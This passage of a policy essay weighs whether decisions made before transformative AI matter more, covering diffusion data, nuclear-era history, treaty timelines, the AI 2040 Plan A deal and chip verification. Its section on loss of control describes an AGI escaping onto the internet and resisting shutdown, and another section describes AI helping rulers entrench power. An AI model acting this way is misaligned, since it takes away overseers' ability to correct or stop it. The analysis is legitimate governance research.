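In 2026 they kept the theory and became more explicit about where it might fail. Narayanan said in his keynote that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that self-improvement would quickly lead to humanlike AI, economically transformative AI or superintelligence. He sees each of these as a separate achievement that does not automatically bring the others. A cancer drug designed by a superintelligent AI would still have to go through clinical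 trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan also accepts one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks today's models would transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, because people would gradually remove the obstacles to using them. If so, the models of 2026 may already be transformative by Karnofsky's definition but have little visible effect by 2030.

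According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. That would make the economy 5% larger after ten years than it would have been without AI. Cotra's definition of transformative AI required growth of 20 to 30% a year.

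### What adoption and output data show

So far, most of the data fit slow effects. The Census Bureau puts the share of US businesses using AI at a quarter, but Fortune reported in December that it was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies that reported any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

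Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between occasional and daily use. They argue that counting users exaggerates adoption and that hours of use are a better measure. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

AI companies' revenue is evidence against slow effects, since few technologies can have found paying customers so quickly. At about $100 billion a year, it is still only around a thousandth of the world economy, so for now both sides can cite it. If it merely triples each year, it will reach $900 billion in late 2028, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects will take decades.

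Software is the best place to test the theory because programmers adopted AI early and face few legal barriers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports an eightfold rise in lines of code, citing what appears to be the same study, which covered 100,000 developers.

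They explain the gap by dividing a programmer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that people can answer for. AI has mainly sped up the writing. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of writing's share of the work. If programmers write code eight times as fast and release 30% more software, writing must have been about 26% of the work. If they write it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% rise), writing was about 36%. Narayanan's own estimate is about a third. On these figures, even instant and perfect coding would raise releases by only 36 to 56% above their pre-AI level.

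That ceiling holds only if AI never helps much with deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will hold, because once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can buy the same decision and people move on to harder ones. This is a better argument about jobs than about output, because a company whose AI could handle customers' requests and test its own code would release far more software, whatever its staff did next. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly add that society can choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms, but a company or government under pressure may choose otherwise.

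*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a code change is an early step in delivering software, and the study does not show that customers got twice as much.

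Employment has changed less than headlines about layoffs suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at companies that blamed AI for cutting software jobs and found that all of them had other reasons, usually financial trouble. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers who lost their jobs. However, companies that need fewer people tend to slow hiring rather than fire workers, and AI's effect on hiring is larger. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that software engineering jobs were still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have without AI.

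### Uses that need not wait for the economy

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, disputes the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's comparisons with how fast people adopted earlier technologies. It also argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. The larger problem with applying the essay's theory to the critical-window argument is that the essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which it says involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Premise 2 is largely about power between states, so the theory omits much of what the premise covers.

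Armed forces can be slow to change too. An army that wants to use AI throughout its units has to retrain soldiers and rewrite its plans, much as factory owners had to rebuild. But a spy agency that uses AI to break into foreign networks needs only a small expert team and enough computing power.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders against cyberattacks, because they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first. Google, for instance, has built language models into the tools it uses to test open-source software. But a fix protects only those who install it. Thousands of hospitals and water companies have to do so, while an attacker needs to find just one that hasn't. Slow diffusion therefore delays defence more than attack, so if hospitals adopt technology as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts, there is more reason to worry about cyberattacks. Newport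 doubts claims about superintelligence but still expects more "cyber mayhem". He points to attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, which he blames on reckless experiments by OpenAI with its agents.

AI companies can also automate their own research, using their own staff and computers, before any other firm has changed how it works. *Monday AI Radar 12* quotes Dean Ball, who wrote in February 2026 that the leading American AI companies had begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. Narayanan argues that the resulting AI would still meet obstacles outside the laboratory. This is convincing for medicine, where trials take years, but much less so for finding weaknesses in software, where an AI can test its work in minutes.

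### What each side should expect by 2028

Sarma and colleagues propose that anyone with long timelines should reconsider them if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if more than half of AI research is substantially automated. If the 50% time horizon was one working week in November 2026, it reaches three weeks in spring 2027 at the recent pace of doubling, or in autumn 2027 at the old pace of seven months. Anyone who expects AI to still be failing at software projects of that length in 2028 must therefore expect the trend to break, or think that it holds only for unusually tidy projects.

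The table gives other signs to look for by the end of 2028. The one about forecasting comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, and the rest are inferences from the arguments above.

| Claim | If it is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | Researchers still reject most papers that agents write on open-ended questions | They would be glad to have written many of them |
| AGI is far off | A model is no better at a company's work after a year there, unless someone retrains it | It improves with experience, as a new employee does |
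| People with good tools are near the limit on some tasks | AI does not clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections and wars | It beats them by a wide margin |
| Effects will be slow | Developers release at most about 50% more software than before AI | They release several times as much |
| Effects will be slow | The number of software engineers is still growing | It is falling fast, even at profitable companies |
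| Effects will be slow | AI adds no more than about half a point to US growth | Growth is well above anything in recent decades |

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, so part of their theory can be tested even sooner. But even if the last three rows all turn out as they expect in 2028, AGI could still be close, because AI companies could be automating their own research at the same time. The balance of power could also have shifted unnoticed, since a government that gained a large advantage in breaking into its rivals' networks would try to keep it secret, and surveys of businesses would not detect it.

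## Whether decisions made before transformative AI count for more

According to premise 2, the shifts in power AI brings are hard to reverse. According to premise 3, states can influence them more before transformative AI than after it. Together, these premises imply that a window is open now and will close. It might close for at least five reasons, which don't apply equally to every state or decision.

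### Windows, deadlines and ordinary haste

In the formula *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, *r* is the share of the harm that preparation averts and *C* is the cost of preparation, so *r*/*C* measures how much a decision achieves for its cost. A period is a critical window for a decision if *r*/*C* is much higher then than afterwards.

A town can lay water pipes under a new road cheaply before builders surface it. Afterwards the town has to dig up the road first, perhaps at ten times the cost. The time before surfacing is a critical window. A deadline is stricter because *r* falls to zero once the deadline passes, as with a vote that arrives after the polls close. Insulating a house is an ordinary case for acting early, because each winter of delay wastes some fuel, but the work costs about the same next year and does as much good from then on.

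The critical-window argument doesn't depend on a strict deadline, so it can still hold if states keep some influence after transformative AI arrives. But the usual benefits of acting early aren't enough to support it, since most sensible policies are better adopted sooner. The window also varies by decision, and could close years earlier for deciding who may command an army of machines than for deciding who may mine asteroids.

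### A decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A state with such a lead could ignore everyone else, so other states would have little influence over anything they had not settled before it gained that lead.

The lead could be military. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told the US Senate that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding weaknesses that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. The lead could also be economic. Being a year ahead makes an economy 2% larger than its rival if both grow by 2% a year, but twice as large if both double every year.

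But the follower is still only a year behind, so the gap lasts only if the leader uses it to hold the follower back, for example by claiming scarce resources first. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones, and warns that governments who confuse the two may overreact to a brief lead or overlook a lasting one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any lead would be decisive unless AI improved very fast and took the world by surprise. In a discussion of Bostrom's book under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would be smaller than the world's armed forces even if it became 1,000 times as productive, and that they could confiscate what it had built. The leading AI companies now spend many times that budget, so a much smaller jump in productivity would be enough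 for them to match the armed forces.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a different objection in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or block every way of delivering them. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the attack realistically. As an invented example, an attack with 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could make it harder still with decoys, or by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade.

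Fearon's argument is convincing for nuclear-armed states defending their vital interests. But most states have no nuclear weapons, and many have little AI of their own. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). States with no nuclear weapons and little AI could lose most of their bargaining power even if no one can conquer Russia or China.

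Leaders' expectation of a lead can also be dangerous, even if no state ever gains one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that expecting the first state to reach AGI to win an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race, which itself endangers the United States.

### Entrenched rule

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or leak information. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study how to prepare for an intelligence explosion, argue that AI soldiers and officials could remove this check. AI could also search surveillance footage for dissenters. Because copies of software are exact, a regime could store a perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies of it.

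This window could close before transformative AI arrives. An AI helping people who already hold high office to seize complete control would not need to be as capable as one seizing it alone, so moderately capable AI might be enough. Those people would then also control any more capable AI developed later.

Permanent rule would require AI that stays loyal whatever happens, and nobody yet knows how to build that. A regime that kept copying one version of its AI might also fall behind countries that kept improving theirs, though that would not necessarily bring it down. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons will still prevent conquest, which is the best reason to doubt that one state will dominate the world. If he is right, nuclear weapons will also protect entrenched dictatorships, as they now protect the Kim family's rule in North Korea, and that is a reason to fear lasting tyranny within some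 states.

### Loss of human control

If people lose control of AI, their later decisions may not matter. Mitre describes an AGI that escapes onto the internet, pursues goals its designers did not intend and resists attempts to turn it off. It could do irreversible damage without a decisive strategic advantage, for example by destroying both civilisation and itself, which would end any chance of correcting the mistake. If control were lost this suddenly, decisions about how to train and test such an AI would help only if they were made before it arrived.

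People could also lose control gradually. Governments and companies might hand more and more work to AI because their rivals were doing so, until they could no longer manage without it. In that case the window would close slowly, and people would have many chances to change course, though competition would discourage them from taking any.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool under human control, and early failures might show engineers what to fix. It is also unclear how much today's safety methods will help with systems that work differently. These objections weaken the case for setting detailed technical rules now. They matter less to the case for giving someone the authority to stop a dangerous system, because that authority does not depend on how the system works.

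### Cheap training and hidden projects

Inspectors can find a project more easily if it needs an enormous data centre. Better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fivefold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1.6 million in four years, and almost any state could train one in secret.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, suggests accounting for how companies and countries use their chips, so that little computing power goes unexplained. He thinks this could work for the most advanced AI systems as long as chip production stays expensive and concentrated, but not for the many smaller ones.

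Four years from now a secret project of that size would be far behind the leading models, and states with the best AI might be able to defend against it. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is losing a war to a more advanced rival, but less so if it is a terrorist group designing a pathogen, because the group only needs a model good enough for that task. Fearon considers the spread of such weapons a bigger threat than a decisive lead.

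Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that this window ever existed. According to the collection's editors, they think military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing a state's economic and military secrets. If so, inspections are already very difficult, and states lose less by waiting.

### Not knowing who will win

Today neither the United States nor China can be sure of reaching superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this uncertainty makes it easier to agree on fair terms, because a government should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

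A simple model shows when the argument works. In it, the value of a share is its square root, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. A guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2. If two rivals each think they have a 60% chance of winning everything, each will accept any share above 36% (0.6 squared), so an equal split satisfies both. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each demands at least 64%, so no split can satisfy both.

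Uncertainty about who will win therefore helps only if the rivals are not too confident. Even then, the deal has to bind the winner once nobody else can enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might one day enforce treaties, for instance if each side could verify that the other's automated army would obey the agreement. But states have to make the deal before they know who will win, and the technology to enforce it may not exist by then.

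### Reasons to wait

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. The critical-window argument is mainly about the risks of acting late, but acting early is risky too, because rules based on mistaken predictions can last. The Outer Space Treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and a mistake in a comparable AI treaty could last as long.

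Whether a government should wait depends on how much it would learn by waiting. Suppose that acting now averts 10% of the harm, and that acting in five years, with better knowledge, averts 30%. If there is a 20% chance that the window closes before then, waiting averts 24% on average, which is better than acting now. If acting later would avert only 12%, waiting averts 9.6% on average, and the government should act now. Research on which measures work could therefore be worth more than an early rule, but governments should not delay a measure whose merits are already clear.

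A disaster or a near miss could also open a better window later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) found that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Both conditions held in 1946, after a world war that ended with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But counting on a warning is risky, because governments might not be able to recover from the first disaster. Fear can also push policy toward conflict, and in the late 1940s it led some people to call for war.

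AI might make agreement easier. Two states could send AI negotiators that know their secrets, reach a deal, and then forget everything except its terms. In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that AGI could prevent wars that start by misunderstanding, because it could predict how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what the others can do, so faster progress would be safer if rivals could observe it. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He points out that AI companies once held models back for months before release, but now give outside testers days or weeks.

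Kreps's argument requires openness, but a race gives states good reasons for secrecy. Help from AI also has to arrive before the harm it is meant to prevent, so MacAskill and Moorhouse divide problems by timing. They argue that governments can leave some problems, such as finding new drugs, to future AI. Governments should prepare now for problems that will arise before AI can help, and for those where the chance to act will have passed by then.

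### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For part of that time, US officials seriously discussed giving up this monopoly. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a powerful United Nations authority. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN, telling delegates that they faced a choice between life and death. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with his own plan. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the terms of these proposals.

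| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of nuclear work | A UN authority owns all uranium mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, but private firms may mine and refine | States keep control, and two UN committees oversee the agreement |
| American bombs | The US hands them over at the end of a series of stages | The same, but a survey of Soviet resources comes first | The US destroys them within three months |
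| Cheating | Plants are spread between countries, so that none is helpless if the system fails | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto stays |

In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The US nuclear monopoly gave it less of a window to use force than people often assume. The US had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had little idea where Soviet nuclear plants were, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Europe. Several American generals still favoured a preventive attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the US to threaten war.

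The chance of an agreement was probably small too. After August 1945 Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that under the Baruch Plan it would have to give up both first. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks would have failed for several independent reasons, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, might have saved them. A temporary lead is therefore not enough to support premise 3, because a state can be far ahead and still have few ways to turn its lead into a lasting settlement.

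The United States used the window it had only half-heartedly. By mid-1946 the US government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union. American officials also thought they had plenty of time. In September 1944 the government's scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A better estimate would have made the talks more urgent. It might also have strengthened the case for attacking first. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more alarming view of Soviet progress, together with better intelligence on targets, could have made a strike a realistic option.

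The episode also illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on supplying countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. Experts believed in 1946 that such fuel was possible, but it isn't. If governments had adopted the plan, the UN might have spread bomb material around the world, believing it was harmless.

**The closing of the window settled one question for good.** The Soviet test effectively ended the chance of a central atomic authority, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 warheads by 1959, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. Williams (2005), of the Carnegie Endowment, writes that Baruch's fearful prophecy proved all too accurate.

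But arms control continued after 1949. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* appeared, the superpowers had signed agreements in Moscow and were preparing for a second round of strategic arms talks. A treaty to reduce those weapons followed in 1991. These later agreements were possible partly because the monopoly had ended. Zaidi and Dafoe think the two sides could have reached a bargain more easily in 1946 if their forces had been equal. If they are right, the end of the first window for agreement helped create a later one, though only after an enormous arms race.

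AI may not offer the same second chance. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads add little, so the superpowers could accept limits without fearing that a small disadvantage would be fatal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Private companies also do most of the work on AI, and its dangers are harder to see than a destroyed city. One case can't show how often second chances come, but it does show that missing the best moment can do great harm even when another chance comes later.

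### Two rivals who know the date

American officials in the 1940s did not know when their nuclear monopoly would end. Suppose instead that two rival states learn that AGI will arrive on 1 January 2032, whatever either of them does. The first to get it wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. Either state could start a war before then. Each would have an even chance of winning the prize but would lose 15 from the fighting, so war has an expected value of 35 for each.

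If both states have an even chance of being first to AGI, waiting is worth 50 to each and neither attacks. An agreement to split the prize equally is also worth 50 to each and removes the risk, so cautious governments should sign one. If one state is clearly ahead, with a 90% chance of being first, waiting is worth only 10 to the other, which would rather fight. The leader could offer it 40 to keep the peace, but once the leader has AGI, nothing forces it to keep that promise. In this example, the weaker state prefers war whenever its chance of being first is below 35%.

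The danger of war therefore comes from knowing who will probably win a prize too large to give up. Burdette and Demelash similarly find, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first. Knowing the date does not itself cause the war, but it adds to the danger because the weaker state then knows how long it has left to strike.

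Governments that knew the date could work backwards from it to decide when to start each measure, and nobody could justify delay by saying that AGI was decades off. But time pressure can also lead to worse decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Knowing the date also would not show rivals how dangerous AGI was. A RAND study that models the race as a game finds that states will keep having reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks.

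If transformative AI were due in 2060 instead, the weaker state would have decades to catch up and little reason to attack now. The rivals would also have less reason to settle terms in the 2020s, since by the 2050s they would know much more about the technology and might have different governments and enemies. There could still be a critical window, but it would probably open much later.

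## Short timelines as a reason for an international agreement now

Governments can't produce a treaty on AI quickly. Diplomats have to agree on terms, engineers have to build ways to check compliance, inspectors need training, and legislatures have to approve the result. Premise 4 is about these delays. Some people who accept it conclude that the United States and China should start negotiating limits on AI now, without waiting to learn when transformative AI will arrive.

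### How long earlier treaties took

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The last column of the table shows when an AI treaty would take effect if formal talks began in January 2027 and moved at the same pace as each of these treaties.

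| Treaty | First step | Formal talks | Signing | In force | From talks to force | AI treaty at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1958, Irish proposal at the UN | August 1965, first US draft | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months | August 2031 |
| INF | 1979, NATO's offer to negotiate | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years 7 months | August 2033 |
| Montreal | 1974, first scientific warning | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month | February 2029 |

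If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, only the Montreal pace is fast enough to bring a treaty into force first. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, all three paces are fast enough. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, none of the three is fast enough.

Political disagreement caused much of the delay. The Soviet Union left the INF talks for more than a year, but in February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped tying the missiles to other disputes, and the two sides signed within ten months. The Montreal talks were quick partly because governments had already agreed on a framework, the Vienna Convention, in 1985, and because few companies made the chemicals, just as few companies make advanced AI chips.

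Inspections can take longer to set up than the treaty they enforce. The NPT relied on an existing body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, yet governments did not settle on a standard inspection agreement until 1971. American inspectors were visiting Soviet bases a month after the INF Treaty took effect, but they only had to count missiles at listed sites. An AI inspector would have to find out what a chip is calculating, which is much harder to observe than a missile.

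A US president can save time by making a deal that is not formally a treaty and so does not need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was such a deal, but the next president withdrew from it in 2018, a little over two years after it took effect.

### The deal in AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make such a deal. The group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. The American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and cheat when it suits them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer, Scott Alexander, contributed to the scenario. The plan has roughly these steps:

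1. AI dominates the US election of 2028, and the new president proposes a deal to China. The two countries declare their computing power and pause all new training.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, so that factories ship only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check.
3. They trace existing chips. The largest data centres use too much electricity to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The group expects to find 98.5% of all chips.
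4. The chips go into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install equipment that shows what the other side is running.
5. Training resumes in public. Companies publish their algorithms and training methods but keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves. Governments can agree to ban methods that look dangerous.
6. In the early 2030s both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate.
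7. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI as good as the best human experts, and use it for alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.
8. Around 2040, once they are confident that this research has succeeded, they allow superintelligence.

The deal mainly forbids an intelligence explosion driven by automated research. Other countries and companies then catch up, because they can read the leaders' methods and the leaders can't race ahead in secret. Figures in Davidson (2026), *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, imply that the US share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%.

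In *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), the chips built under the deal are supposed to be destroyed if the deal ends. China puts its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could easily reach them, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. Each side would destroy its data centres rather than let the other seize them. The group calls this arrangement Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

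In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal. The deal delays it by ten years, which is a compromise. Kokotajlo thinks alignment research needs years and would probably take human researchers more than a decade without AI's help. But Alexander gives three reasons not to wait much past 2040. Treaties lapse, as the START agreements on nuclear weapons did after about thirty years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could gain a decisive lead in a little over a decade. And training keeps getting cheaper, so inspectors would eventually miss some dangerous projects.

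In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says he and his co-authors put the chance that governments will adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20%. Even with the plan in place, he sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The capacity to halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposes that governments build the ability to halt frontier AI development before they decide whether to halt it. This "Off Switch" would consist of the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop development on demand. A government that doubts the danger could still want one, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists. MIRI expects that a halt will be necessary, perhaps for decades.

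*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that shows what a halt would involve. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models.

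A limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, because algorithms keep improving. If they become three times more efficient each year, a training run of 10^22 operations could match what 10^24 achieves today in a little over four years. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on algorithms. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so Scher and colleagues propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

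| | AI 2040: Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pauses, then resumes under a shared ceiling | Stays below a fixed limit on computation |
| Research on algorithms | Public, with bans on particular methods | Restricted by law |
| Chips | Numbers keep growing, in places a rival can reach | Stay in use under monitoring |
| Superintelligence | About 2040 | Only when it is safe, possibly decades later |

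The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a halt, which it calls Plan S. It says whether to halt depends on how long an agreement would last and whether training more capable AI early would help with safety. If a deal could hold for fifty years, halting would be the more cautious choice. If the deal will probably collapse within ten, a halt would leave researchers with weaker AI to help them before the race resumes.

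Scher and colleagues also argue that, however long negotiations take, governments need to halt AI development before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such AI may be close. A treaty that restricted only training would have done more in 2025 than it would do now.

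### Terms that both sides could accept

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman doubts that the American and Chinese governments could ever agree on Plan A. He argues that China would sign to get American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

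In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), Kokotajlo answers a similar criticism by saying that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. That explains why the follower would want one, but not why the leader would. The leader has to believe that winning the race is itself dangerous, and a simple calculation shows how dangerous it is.

Suppose the United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a race, and that the race has a chance *q* of ending in catastrophe for everyone. If winning everything is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, racing is worth 0.7 × (1 − *q*) to the United States. An equal split is worth 0.5, or 0.425 after allowing for Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe under the plan, so the United States should prefer the deal only if *q* is above 39%. Under the square-root model used earlier for sharing the future,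 half of everything is worth about 0.71 before allowing for that risk, and the threshold drops to 14%. China, with a 30% chance of winning, would accept the deal under either valuation even if *q* were only 15%.

Friedman's objection is therefore strong if the president puts the danger at 5% but weak if the president puts it at 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so he finds the terms easy to accept. Mowshowitz does not endorse the plan as written, but in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) he replies to this kind of objection. He argues that concessions often look impossible until a crisis changes what leaders want, just as lockdowns looked impossible before COVID-19. This is true of some crises, but it gives no reason to expect an AI crisis to come early enough.

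The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan also has no procedure for settling disputes. When a Chinese company in the story finds a way for AI to learn on the job, the two presidents shout at each other until they agree on a ban. Without such a procedure, governments might hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy. Kokotajlo says his group debated how much structure to impose, and would welcome a better design.

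Friedman favours starting with much smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and limited access to civilian data centres. Kokotajlo, who has also moved toward a gradual approach, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because China builds on American progress and would slow down too. Scher and colleagues warn that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Both could be right, since a follower can reach the frontier quickly by copying and then struggle to go further alone.

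### Checking what chips are doing

The plan also depends on equipment that mostly does not exist yet. Finding the chips is easier than telling whether they are being used for permitted or forbidden work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and that few companies have enough of it.

Training keeps changing a model's weights, while serving customers reuses the same weights. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* describes one design that uses this difference. A small device on the circuit board computes a short fingerprint of each set of weights sent to the chip. A few thousand different fingerprints would be consistent with ordinary use, whereas a huge number would suggest that somebody is training a model.

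A working paper from MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a more thorough method. Equipment records evidence of each calculation, and several independent trusted computers repeat the work to check the results. Inspectors also cut the data centre off from outside networks, account for its resources and wipe memory where hidden work could be stored. Such detail may be necessary if, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues, totals such as the share of computing power spent on training reveal too little to catch a determined cheat.

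Estimates of when the technology could be ready vary. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups building it, says one to two years. The fingerprint proposal estimates that new circuits inside the chip could ship in 2028 at the earliest, and only if Nvidia could accept changes immediately, though changes to circuit boards or software could come sooner. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's story goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, even though the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and preventing leaks as not started or not on track.

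The group concedes that slower progress would make its plan riskier and more expensive. But engineers can build and test the verification equipment before diplomats agree on anything. Kokotajlo estimates that it would cost a few billion dollars at first and add only 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Verification research is therefore the easiest part of premise 4 to act on. Even a government that expects transformative AI in the 2040s could pay for it now, as Harack (2025) recommends in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

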